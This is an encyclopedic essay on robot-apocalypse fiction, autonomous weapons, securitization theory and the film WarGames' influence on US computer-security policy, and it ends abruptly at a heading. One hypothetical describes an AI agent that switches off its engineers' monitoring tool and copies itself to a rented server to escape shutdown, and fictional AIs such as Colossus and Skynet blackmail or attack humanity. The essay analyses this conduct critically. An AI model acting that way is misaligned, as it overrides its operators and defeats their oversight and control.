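# Apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic stories in debates about AI and robot warfare

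## Robot apocalypse stories and the two dangers they mix

An apocalyptic narrative is a story or argument about a coming catastrophe that ends the present order. A post-apocalyptic narrative begins after the catastrophe and tells of survivors, ruins and what could have prevented it. Since the 1920s, writers and film-makers have produced many stories of both kinds in which machines destroy or rule humanity, and people who argue about real artificial intelligence (AI) and real weapons still borrow from them constantly. In September 2026, for example, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) titled a discussion on American public radio *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*.

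Most of these stories mix two dangers that have different causes in real life. The first is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. People build these weapons and use them against other people. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. This can happen without a robot or a weapon. Campaigners and newspapers call autonomous weapons "killer robots", a term that tends to bring both dangers to mind.

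### Before and after the end

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word meaning revelation. CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, starts from that etymology in its founding brochure, *Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Postapocalyptic Studies* (2020). On its account, the end of a world reveals that something in its foundations had doomed it from the start, and a new world, good or bad, begins in the ruins. The centre gives the example of global warming, which is an empirical fact. Public talk about it becomes apocalyptic when people add that the disaster was already implicit in endless industrial growth. The word therefore describes the structure of an argument and leaves open whether the danger is real. That structure comes largely from Jewish and Christian scripture, which some current arguments for military AI still echo.

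In scripture, the end of the world leads to a new beginning, which post-apocalyptic fiction mostly leaves out. According to the dissertation *Visions of after the end*, the genre grew out of crises in which people lost faith in the promise of a new beginning, from the plagues and revolutions of the early nineteenth century through the world wars and the atomic bomb to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its characters survive on what remains of our world, without the beliefs and institutions that used to help people make sense of it.

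James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) contains both kinds of danger. Skynet, a computer network that the contractor Cyberdyne Systems built for American defence, becomes intelligent, judges humanity a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its machines herd the survivors into extermination camps, but by 2029 a resistance led by John Connor is close to victory. Skynet then sends a Terminator, a killing machine in human skin, back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother, Sarah, before she can give birth to him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese fathers John and dies, and Sarah, now pregnant, crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press.

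The film is apocalyptic for the people of 1984, who have the catastrophe ahead of them, and post-apocalyptic for Reese, who has lived through it. Reese remembers the war he warns about, and the audience has seen it too, an advantage no real forecaster has. The film also includes a sceptic, a criminal psychologist who thinks Reese is mad and whose role in the story is to be wrong.

How anyone should respond to the warning is less clear. Nobody prevents the war in the first film; Sarah survives and prepares for it. She tries to prevent it only in *Terminator 2* (1991), where she carves "no fate" into a picnic table and sets out to kill the engineer whose processor will become Skynet. Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English, doubts that Cameron was predicting anything. In her chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she observes that the Los Angeles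 of 1984, with homeless people in the alleys and well-stocked gun shops, already looks much like the Los Angeles of 2029. She takes the films as an attack on governments that pay for weapons contractors and neglect their citizens. If she is right, *The Terminator* reveals something about the present, which fits the old sense of "apocalypse" as revelation.

### The uprising plot from 1920 to 1999

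The plot is older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers from synthetic flesh and sells them around the world, later also as soldiers to put down rebellions. Helena, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, persuades the company's scientist, Dr Gall, to make them more like people. The robots revolt and kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. In the last scene, two robots have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

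Čapek insisted that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". Heffernan recounts that in 1923 Čapek described the factory as an industry that could not stop, because thousands of lives depended on it, and that had come to control the people who thought they controlled it. His characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames himself for giving the robots a human character, including hatred. Busman, the commercial director, thinks the company sold too many of them. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil*, an essay from about 2014, credits the play with both standard explanations for a machine uprising, either that the machines are malicious or that their numbers and momentum are enough without malice.

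In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, an American president hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and is glad to be rid of the burden. Colossus joins up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to blackmail both governments into obedience. Joseph Sargent filmed the novel in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Colossus has no body and commands no robots, and it wants to rule people rather than exterminate them. Skynet is similar, but it tries to exterminate humanity and can attack people in person through robots.

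In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have won long before the first scene. They keep people in tanks as a source of power while a simulation shows them the late twentieth century, and the hero discovers that the war happened generations ago. The critic James Berger published *After the End* in the same year, and Amende (2014) quotes his view that people of the period no longer felt that the end was coming but "that the conclusive catastrophe has already occurred".

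Robot apocalypse stories have kept nearly the same plot for eighty years, though their settings have changed a lot. People build a machine to serve them or fight for them, it wakes up, and humans and machines go to war as two camps. Oddly, this puts all of humanity on one side, whereas in every actual war people fight other people. Because the machine simply wakes up, the writer also doesn't have to explain how a machine made for one purpose comes to pursue another, which is more or less the whole question for researchers who study loss of control.

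The two dangers also join at the awakening, when Skynet changes from a weapon that does what the Pentagon bought it for into a system that has missiles and that nobody can stop. Reese describes the change by saying that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side".

### Taking the two dangers apart

Suppose an army sends up a drone with instructions to circle over a valley for an hour and dive on anything its sensors classify as a missile launcher. The drone mistakes a lorry loaded with pipes for a launcher and destroys it, killing the driver. It was following its instructions and had not rebelled or become more intelligent. Investigators would want to talk to the commander who chose the place and time, the officials who approved the weapon and the company that sold the classifier. The remedies belong to arms control and the law of war, such as prohibited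 targets, limits on area and duration, and perhaps a requirement that a person confirm each attack. Better engineering would help prevent such mistakes, but it would not remove the danger, because a government can aim a flawless drone at its own opponents.

Debates among people who know these weapons tend not to be about machines becoming conscious. In March 2018 Heffernan co-hosted one in Halifax, Canada, between Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh. MacIntosh argued that autonomous weapons would let the "good guys" find and kill the "bad guys" more efficiently. Sharkey showed how easily someone could trick such a machine into picking the wrong target. Many of the students in the audience objected that the debate took war for granted. None of these positions depends on a conscious machine, and neither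 do the usual objections to the weapons that Heffernan lists, which include technical error, breaches of humanitarian law, arms races, use by dictators and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible.

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, the passwords to its servers and the job of keeping a service online. The agent finds that the engineers' monitoring tool slows the service, so it switches the tool off. When the engineers try to shut the agent down, it copies itself to a rented server and keeps running. This case involves no weapon, no enemy and no order to do harm. It results from how the developer trained the system and how much access the company gave it. A weapons treaty would not cover this case. Testing before release might help, as might narrower permissions, monitoring that the agent cannot reach, a shutdown that works,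 or slower development. People who regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, usually have a far more capable version of this agent in mind.

The two dangers can overlap. An armed system can also escape correction, as in *Colossus*, and an AI system out of control would presumably be worse with missiles than without. The same people sometimes warn of both dangers, so a newspaper reader could understandably take them for one subject. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization, and both have since warned about advanced AI in general.

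But treating the two dangers as one subject causes problems, as governments' definitions of autonomous weapons show. In 2018 the German delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness an indispensable attribute of autonomy. The same year, the Chinese delegation said a weapon counted as autonomous only if nobody could terminate it once it had started. Bareis and Bächle call both ideas absurd in their introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. Probably no existing weapon meets the German definition, and few armies would want one that met the Chinese definition. A ban based on either would require its signatories to give up very little, and it would not cover the drone over the valley.

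Horror writers can make good use of the same confusion. In "Metalhead", an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, a doglike robot hunts a woman named Bella across an emptied countryside. Csernatoni (2018), in *Technological Terror, Killer Robots, and Black Mirror's 'Metalhead'*, points out that viewers never learn whether somebody steers the robot or it acts by itself, who sent it, or why Bella has to die. She finds this uncertainty the most terrifying part. In a real case, the missing facts would determine who was responsible. That would be the pilot if somebody steered the robot, whoever launched it if it was an autonomous weapon, or the people who built it and let it run if it had escaped everyone's control.

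### Real systems and the institutions around them

The weapon in service that comes closest to the definition is the Phalanx, a defensive radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since the 1980s. It can detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself, and its crews nicknamed it R2-D2, after the *Star Wars* robot. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known drone of the American "war on terror", is mainly a remote-controlled aircraft. Habsora and Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, are software that helps people choose targets. Lavender reportedly scores residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Heffernan cites an estimate that such systems raised the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Automation can multiply killing even when people still approve the strikes. Bareis and Bächle, writing in 2024, judged that weapons completely beyond human control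 were still largely a conceptual possibility. This is easily mistaken for a claim that no existing weapon picks its own targets, which they did not make.

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lobbies them for a treaty. The Pentagon buys weapons and, through its research agency DARPA, pays for much of the science behind them. Worries about loss of control concern different systems, the general-purpose models and agents of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and come largely from researchers, nonprofits and the companies themselves. Scholars of critical security studies examine both groups. They study how a danger gets presented and accepted as an existential threat (securitization) and how shared pictures of a technological future (sociotechnical imaginaries)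 guide what institutions fund and build.

### Fiction, scenario, forecast, report

Stories about dangerous machines also differ in how much they claim. Fiction, as Heffernan stresses, makes no claim to being factual, so nobody can refute *The Terminator* by explaining how neural networks work, or cite it as evidence. A hypothetical scenario describes what could happen under certain assumptions, and readers can check those assumptions and the steps from them to the outcome. War games are hypothetical scenarios, and so is the short film *Slaughterbots*, although it looks like fiction. Russell took part in it because he wanted something more realistic than the Terminator. A forecast goes further because it is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that later events can count against it. A report is a claim that something has happened, and it needs support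 from witnesses, logs or documents.

People often answer one of these as if it were another. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a British newspaper that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Popular Science replied that he was retelling a science fiction myth, because he had no new finding from robotics to report and the occasion was the release of *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp as a dangerous AI. The film's release explains why the warning appeared that month but has no bearing on whether it was right. The magazine also cited the roboticist Daniel H. Wilson, who called a machine with a command of natural language "very fanciful", but such machines are now in everyday use. That does not prove Hawking right, since a machine that talks well may still do as its owners ask.

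Stories can also change type as people pass them on. Journalists may report a speaker's hypothetical scenario as a real event, which is roughly what happened in 2023 with a story about a rogue drone. Readers also treat novels as forecasts. Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels of the 1990s have earned her a reputation as a prophet of American fascism, but she rejected that role. She wrote in 2000 that all she had done was look at the problems people were neglecting and "give them about 30 years to grow".

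## How critical security studies examines a claimed threat

Critical security studies examines how people persuade others to act on a warning, including who does the persuading and who benefits from it. Its best-known tool is the theory of securitization. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver sketched the theory in the late 1980s and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School.

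Scholars at the time disagreed about whether "security" meant only armies and borders or also pollution, migration and recessions. Wæver feared that the broader definition would have no clear limit, and he turned to studying how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter.

### How an issue becomes an emergency

Suppose a city's reservoir is running low. For years nobody outside the water company thinks about it. Then the city council argues about leaks and prices. Later, the mayor announces that the city will run dry in ten days and sends the police to shut off the farmers' pumps without the legally required hearing, and most residents accept this. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would call the issue nonpoliticized at the start, politicized during the council's argument and securitized at the end. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) explain in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen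 School* that once an issue is securitized, officials stop debating it as a political question and deal with it faster, perhaps outside the normal rules.

The mayor in this example is the securitizing actor, the person who declares an existential threat. The city is the referent object, which the speaker says is in danger and needs protection. The residents are the audience, whose acceptance the mayor needs, and shutting the pumps without a hearing is the exceptional measure. If the residents laugh and the farmers get their hearing, the mayor has made only a "securitizing move". In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) describes the threat in this model as something the speaker can only propose and must negotiate with the audience.

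Wæver took the central idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Naming a ship is also an act, neither true nor false, though it fails if a passer-by does it. On Wæver's account, an official who calls something a matter of security likewise performs an act by claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Stritzel notes that analysts then study what happens because somebody declared a threat, instead of asking whether the threat is real.

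The 1998 book lists three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. The speaker should follow the "grammar" of security by describing a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should also hold a position that the audience respects on security matters. Finally, the threat should have features that make it easy to believe in, such as tanks on a border or a visibly empty reservoir. According to the book, it is usually better in the long run to move an issue back into ordinary public debate, a process it calls desecuritization.

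### Colin Powell at the Security Council

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Foreign ministers represented thirteen of the council's fifteen members, according to CNN's *Colin Powell Addresses Security Council* (2003).

The speech fits the theory closely. In the White House's transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), Powell calls Iraq's weapons "real and present dangers to the region and to the world" and warns that terrorists might get hold of them. His referent objects also include the American people and the Council itself. He tells its members, in an argument aimed at them, that the Council "places itself in danger of irrelevance" if it lets Iraq defy it. He makes the threat urgent by saying that leaving Saddam Hussein with these weapons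 for "a few more months or years" is not an option after September 11. He is vague only about the exceptional measure. Near the end he speaks of "serious consequences", a phrase from an earlier Council resolution, but does not explicitly ask for war.

The helpful conditions were also present. Powell was a former general whom many foreign governments trusted more than they trusted the rest of the administration. Iraq had killed 5,000 Kurds with mustard and nerve gas in 1988, and in 1995 it had admitted to having biological weapons. Powell reminded the Council that less than a teaspoon of anthrax in an envelope had shut down the US Senate in 2001. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. He said the photographs were hard for the average person to interpret and "hard for me", so he passed on what the experts saw in them.

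Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, wrote on the day of the speech that Powell had shown Iraq to be deceiving the inspectors, but that most nations had heard no new evidence of a danger urgent or severe enough to justify an invasion. They could accept much of what Powell said and still reject his conclusion. The Iraqi government rejected the evidence too, and complained in a reply published by ReliefWeb, a UN information service, that Powell had misquoted the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix.

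The United States and its allies invaded in March although the Council never authorized the war. Congress had voted for the use of force the previous October, and most Americans supported it. Stritzel complains that the theory leaves unclear whether securitization has succeeded in such cases, because its founders never settled which audience matters when there are several, or what counts as persuading one. He also wonders how the model could apply to a dictator, whose audience may keep quiet out of fear. A sensible approach is probably to ask what each audience's consent was needed for. Congress could provide money and legal authority at home. The Council could provide authority under international law, but didn't. Turkey's parliament could provide a route into northern Iraq, and when it voted against this on March 1, the Pentagon had to change its invasion plan.

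After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles. HISTORY.com's *Secretary of State Colin Powell speaks at UN, justifies US invasion* (2019) reports that many people in Powell's government had already identified his talking points as misleading or untrue. Powell later called the speech a "blot" on his record.

### Officials, silent victims and threats to everyone

Unlike Powell's speech, much security work is undramatic. The French scholar Didier Bigo, who studied police and border officials, argued that they produce threats through daily routine, using databases, visa checks and risk profiles to sort people into the safe and the suspect. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, lists the work of Bigo and Jef Huysmans, under the name "insecuritization", as one of the main European alternatives to the Copenhagen School. Thierry Balzacq also studied the tools that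 carry out security policy, and he paid more attention to the audience than the school's founders had. He argued that a speaker succeeds by fitting the message to what listeners already feel, need and have lived through. Using Bigo's and Balzacq's work, an analyst can look for a threat in a procurement form or a watch list, which may stay in use for years after a speech is forgotten.

Ken Booth, who taught in Wales, disagreed with Wæver about whether security is a good thing. Wæver thought that when an issue becomes a security matter, ordinary politics has usually failed to handle it. Booth wanted people to have more security, which he defined as "survival plus", where the plus is some freedom from threats that determine a person's whole life. He called security and emancipation "two sides of the same coin" (quoted in E-International Relations). In Booth's view, poverty or a brutal police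 force can count as insecurity even if nobody in authority has declared a threat. An analyst using his approach in 2003 would have started with the Iraqis, who had their own government to fear as well as the coming bombs. Peoples and Vaughan-Williams (2010) point out in *Critical Security Studies* that some writers reserve the name "Critical Security Studies", with capitals, for this Welsh School. The wider sense, which includes the Copenhagen School, is more useful here.

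Securitization theory studies speech, so it can miss threats to people who cannot safely speak. Lene Hansen's 2000 article "The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma" makes this point. One of its examples is women in Pakistan who faced so-called honour killings. A woman who reports the danger may bring on the violence she fears, so she makes no securitizing move, and an analyst who studies only speeches finds no threat. Silence alone proves little, since people are also silent about dangers that don't exist. The analyst therefore has to look for other evidence, such as court records, hospital admissions or the testimony of people who escaped.

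In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) turned to very large threats. Their earlier work had concentrated on what they called the middle level, where states and nations fear one another. A macrosecuritization operates above that level, covering a bloc of states or even all of humanity, and presents smaller fears as parts of one larger threat. During the Cold War, for instance, a government could present a local rebellion as part of the world struggle over communism and ask for American or Soviet weapons. In warnings about nuclear war or climate change, the referent object, meaning whatever is said to be threatened, is humanity. Analysts can use the concept to notice who gains by attaching a local quarrel to a global danger.

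Claims of existential risk are macrosecuritizations if enough people accept them, which raises the question of who counts as the audience. *The function of Functional Actors*, an article on who can contest a securitization, concludes that only a few kinds of people can, chiefly those whom the speaker has promised to protect. When somebody promises to protect humanity, everyone alive should therefore be able to object. But no parliament represents all of humanity, and in practice a few governments, companies and experts respond on its behalf.

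### Disasters that have not happened

The addition most relevant to AI came from the study of computer networks. In the 1998 book, the Copenhagen School had mentioned the Pentagon's fear of hackers only as an attempted securitization without wider effects. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought later events had made this judgement outdated, and they asked what was distinctive about arguments for cyber security.

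Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term "hypersecuritization" for an argument that rests on a rapid cascade of disasters, none of which has taken place. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, ran an exercise in 1996 in which Russians looted Western banks by computer, viruses caused plane and train crashes, airbases lost power, cash machines failed and someone manipulated the stock market. Cold War planners also argued from a war that had not happened, but they could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who warned of cyber attacks had no such precedent and borrowed one, as in the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor". They had to imagine what nobody had seen, so science fiction in this literature is less far-fetched than it may sound, as Hansen and Nissenbaum remark in a footnote.

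Because the predicted disaster has no precedent, sceptics can always accuse the speaker of exaggeration. The speaker can answer that the disaster would be so large that ignoring the warning is reckless, and that nobody can prove it won't happen. Buzan had earlier defined hypersecuritization as a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that somebody knows its real size, and because people tend to apply the word to warnings that have already failed to convince. Their definition is fairer to people who give warnings, but less useful for judging whether those warnings are right.

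Everyday experience can make a large-scale scenario more believable. A person whose credit card number has been stolen finds it easier to imagine Russians emptying a bank. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes did not receive their medicines because a server had broken down, without any attack. Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe "technification", in which speakers hand an issue to technical experts as though it involved no political choices. Most people cannot check what the experts tell them, much as they could not check Powell's claims about satellite photographs of bunkers.

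Hansen and Nissenbaum's main case is Estonia. In the spring of 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of a park in the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and then a flood of internet traffic took down the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Estonian ministers spoke of a national security situation, and newspapers called it the first war in cyberspace. But investigators could not trace the attacks to the Russian state, the attackers had not touched the power grid, and a British newspaper observed that "in Estonia no one died". Estonia could not convince its NATO allies to treat the attack as one on all of them, but NATO did send experts, adopt a policy on cyber defence and support a new centre for it in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a partial success. As with Powell, the claim won support for some measures but not others.

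### Futures that institutions build towards

Securitization theory works best when somebody raises an alarm. It is less useful for studying the long periods in which an army or a company builds towards a future that its staff take for granted. Security scholars have borrowed the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared pictures of a technological future, to study these periods.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in two countries. American officials pictured the state as a responsible regulator that had to contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw the atom as a means of national development. Institutions and protests differed between the two countries even though the physics was the same. In 2015 Jasanoff widened the definition to cover groups other than nations. She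 defined an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that is "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". This means that many people share it, it is built into budgets, laws or agencies, and people act it out in public. A billionaire's private dream of cities on Mars would not qualify until others shared it and an institution began to work towards it.

*Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) surveys how scholars of war use the concept of imaginaries and finds three research traditions behind it. Research on social imaginaries concerns the pictures through which people understand their life together. The classic example is Benedict Anderson's study of the nation as an imagined community. Research on sociotechnical imaginaries began with Jasanoff. Research on security imaginaries has a longer history in the study of international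 relations. Mary Kaldor argued in 1990 that the Cold War in Europe was an "imaginary war" that was kept going by military exercises, war games and espionage, and that helped both superpowers deal with tensions at home. Jutta Weldes, writing about the Cuban missile crisis, treated a security imaginary as the stock of meanings from which officials build their picture of who "we" are and who threatens us.

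Biegon and colleagues explain that a narrative has a plot and characters, while an imaginary needs neither but may supply the material for them. *The Terminator* is a narrative. In the same journal issue, Watts studies an "offset imaginary", the Pentagon's expectation that AI would preserve America's military lead over its rivals. This expectation has no hero or ending, but it has probably influenced more spending than the film has.

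The survey acknowledges that the research is weak on method. The term "imaginary" has spread faster than agreement about its meaning, and some articles use several kinds of imaginary without explaining how they fit together. Researchers mostly analyse speeches, strategies and policy papers from governments in Europe and North America. Imaginaries are supposed to be collectively held, but an official strategy can't show whether soldiers or voters share its picture of the future. A few researchers watch soldiers or diplomats at work, but it is unclear how far such small groups represent anyone else. Most of this research explains how a policy became thinkable, which is a weaker claim than that a picture of the future caused it. A good case that a film changed a law, for example, needs dates, documents or witnesses that connect the two, and some reason to think that the law would have looked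 different without the film.

In related work, Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measures which words cluster around "safety" in official texts on AI. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, examines techno-eschatology, or talk about technology in religious terms of the end times, salvation and doom.

### Objections and replies

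Tracing a fear of AI to *The Terminator* does not show that the fear is unfounded, since a true belief can have a silly origin. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and tried to keep his patent secret because Wells had shown him what it could lead to. A critic who dismissed Szilard's fear because it came from science fiction would have been wrong about the bomb.

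Scholars of securitization can grant all of this, because their claims concern what a fear does once people accept it. The origin of a fear has only a limited bearing on the evidence. If someone expects a machine uprising only because of a film, their conviction gives nobody else a reason to expect one. The uprising may still be possible, but showing that would take other evidence. Stories can also distort attention, since a metal skeleton with red eyes is easier to fear than a program that scores people on a list. But critics who dismiss a warning as "science fiction" without further argument are judging it by its resemblance to a story, which is what they accuse the other side of doing.

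The charge that the theory cannot tell a justified alarm from a false one is harder to answer, because it is largely correct. In February 2003 a scholar could have identified every securitizing move in Powell's speech without learning whether Iraq had any anthrax. The same analysis would have fitted an entirely true speech. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's answer, which is that being a security matter is a quality "not of threats but of their handling". On this view scholars can criticize the handling even when the threat is real, for instance when a government at war locks up citizens because of their ancestry. That is fair, but preferring ordinary debate to emergency measures is good advice only if there is time for debate, which depends on the threat. Rita Floyd, a theorist of security ethics, has tried to solve this problem with criteria adapted from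 just war theory, including that the threat must really exist. Establishing that requires evidence from inspectors, engineers or tests, which the study of speeches cannot provide.

Close reading helps show where a claim needs checking. Powell showed the Council photographs of bunkers that he said had held chemical munitions and noted that they were clean when the inspectors arrived. He took this as a sign that someone had tipped off the Iraqis. Full bunkers would have proved his case, but he apparently counted empty ones as support too. Listeners don't need secret intelligence to notice when no possible finding would count against a claim. This gives them reason to be suspicious of the claim, but not yet to call it false. Iraq had in fact concealed a biological weapons programme in the early 1990s, and inspectors had needed four years to get an admission.

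Critics of security claims also choose whose harms to count. Powell ended his speech with Saddam Hussein's crimes against the Kurds, the Shia and the Marsh Arabs. A critic who counts only the people killed in the war that followed leaves these victims out, just as a supporter of the war may leave out the dead of Baghdad. Scholars can also benefit professionally from exposing a threat as a construction, just as weapons contractors can benefit from declaring one. Biegon and colleagues cite an argument that academics gain standing in their field by announcing radical new "turns", and they admit to having "skin in the game" themselves.

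No method removes these choices, but scholars can state them openly, as Booth did when he made emancipation his standard, and defend them. They can also ask the same questions of everyone. People who warn of extinction are asking an audience to rank one danger above another, and so are people who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Either ranking may be right, but each needs reasons. Those who tell the public that there is nothing to worry about may also be right, but they need to give reasons too. They also have interests and an audience, and other people may be harmed if they are wrong.

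### Questions for each case

The questions below apply to a warning, a dismissal or a demand to put other harms first. The last question needs different evidence from the rest, and answering the others does not answer it.

- Who told the story or made the claim, in what position, and what did they stand to gain or lose?
- Was it fiction, a hypothetical scenario, a forecast or a report, and did it change from one to another as people passed it on?
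- Did it concern autonomous weapons, loss of control or both, and whom or what did the speaker want to protect?
- Which audiences had to accept it, and which of them did?
- What did people then do that they would probably not have done otherwise, and what connects the story to the decision?
- Whose harms, and whose voices, did the story leave out?
- Apart from the story, what evidence is there that the danger was real?

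## WarGames and the US computer security directive of 1984

John Badham's film *WarGames* opened in American cinemas on June 3, 1983. Fifteen months later, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy on the security of computers and telecommunications. Many people believe the film led to the directive. This is probably the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous machine influencing government policy, although the most famous part of the story is based on people's memories.

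At the start of the film, the air force runs a surprise drill and finds that many of its missile crews will not turn their launch keys. Officials at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, replace the crews with a computer called WOPR. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, has his computer dial one telephone number after another until it reaches WOPR. He starts what he thinks is a game, and WOPR prepares a real launch. The officers are afraid to disconnect it, because a failsafe would then fire every missile. David and WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, get the computer to play tic-tac-toe against itself. After many draws, it simulates its war plans, finds that none produces a winner, and stops.

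The film depicts two separate dangers: an outsider could get into a military computer by telephone, and officials could hand a decision to a machine and be unable to take it back.

### What Reagan asked

The usual version of the story comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's article *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) and his book *Dark Territory*. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday, June 4. The following Wednesday he met his advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms. He put down his index cards, retold the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Memos and studies followed, and Reagan signed the directive on September 17, 1984.

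*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), kept by White House staff, confirms the screening. The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) list Vessey as a participant in the Wednesday meeting, and a note in them names sixteen members of Congress who came. The agenda was an economic summit and the arms talks with Moscow. The briefing papers don't mention the film, and neither does Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, which covers lasers, arms control and a visit from a champion basketball team. The omission proves little, because Reagan also left the film out of his entry for the Camp David weekend, when he had certainly watched it.

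Lou Cannon, who covered Reagan for the *Washington Post*, had already described in a 1991 biography how the president retold the plot. The exchange with Vessey has weaker support. Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, and the wording of the question and answer probably depends on memories some thirty years old. The White House log for June 9 to 16 shows no separate meeting with Vessey, but Reagan attended National Security Council meetings on June 10 and 16, and Vessey could have answered him at either. Walter Parkes, who wrote the screenplay with Lawrence Lasker, did not know that his film had played any part in policy until Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

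What Reagan meant by "something like this" is also unclear. Kaplan takes him to have been asking whether somebody could break into the military's computers. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, gives a different account in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*. He recalls that Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" when the film ended, and he understood her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear war. The president's doctor replied that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to a scene in which David gets a payphone to work with the ring top of a soda can. Weinberg wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that the film had reinforced Reagan's existing fear of an accidental launch, and he did not mention computer security. Reagan may well have worried about both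 dangers, but the directive addressed only the break-in.

### The experts behind the film and the answer

Specialists had known about the weakness for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, warned in a paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around inside it. The Pentagon was about to build such a network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, asked his superior not to burden it with security requirements. He said that would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

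Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, and in 1980 he and Parkes went to ask Ware whether a teenager could plausibly get into NORAD's computer by telephone. As Kaplan tells it, Ware said that the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker also arranged the Camp David screening. His parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he told MEL Magazine that he had spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and called her office the next day.

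Vessey took the president's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for communications and intelligence. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and his old friend Ware sat on the agency's scientific advisory board. Both men knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and they expected other countries to do the same to the United States. The answer Reagan received therefore had a solid basis in the NSA's own activities, but it was not an independent check on the film, because it came from a friend of Ware, who had advised the screenwriters.

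According to Kaplan, Latham was also the main author of NSDD-145. The earliest surviving draft shows that the work began as a revision of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Kenneth deGraffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group of officials to rewrite it. They first met on August 29, 1983, twelve weeks after the screening, and the NSA supplied their draft. At its second meeting, on September 6, the group received a version titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). A CIA official attached a cover note to that version, warning a superior that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy and that the NSA's role was controversial. Neither the film nor Reagan's question appears in the note or the draft.

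### A film clip in Congress

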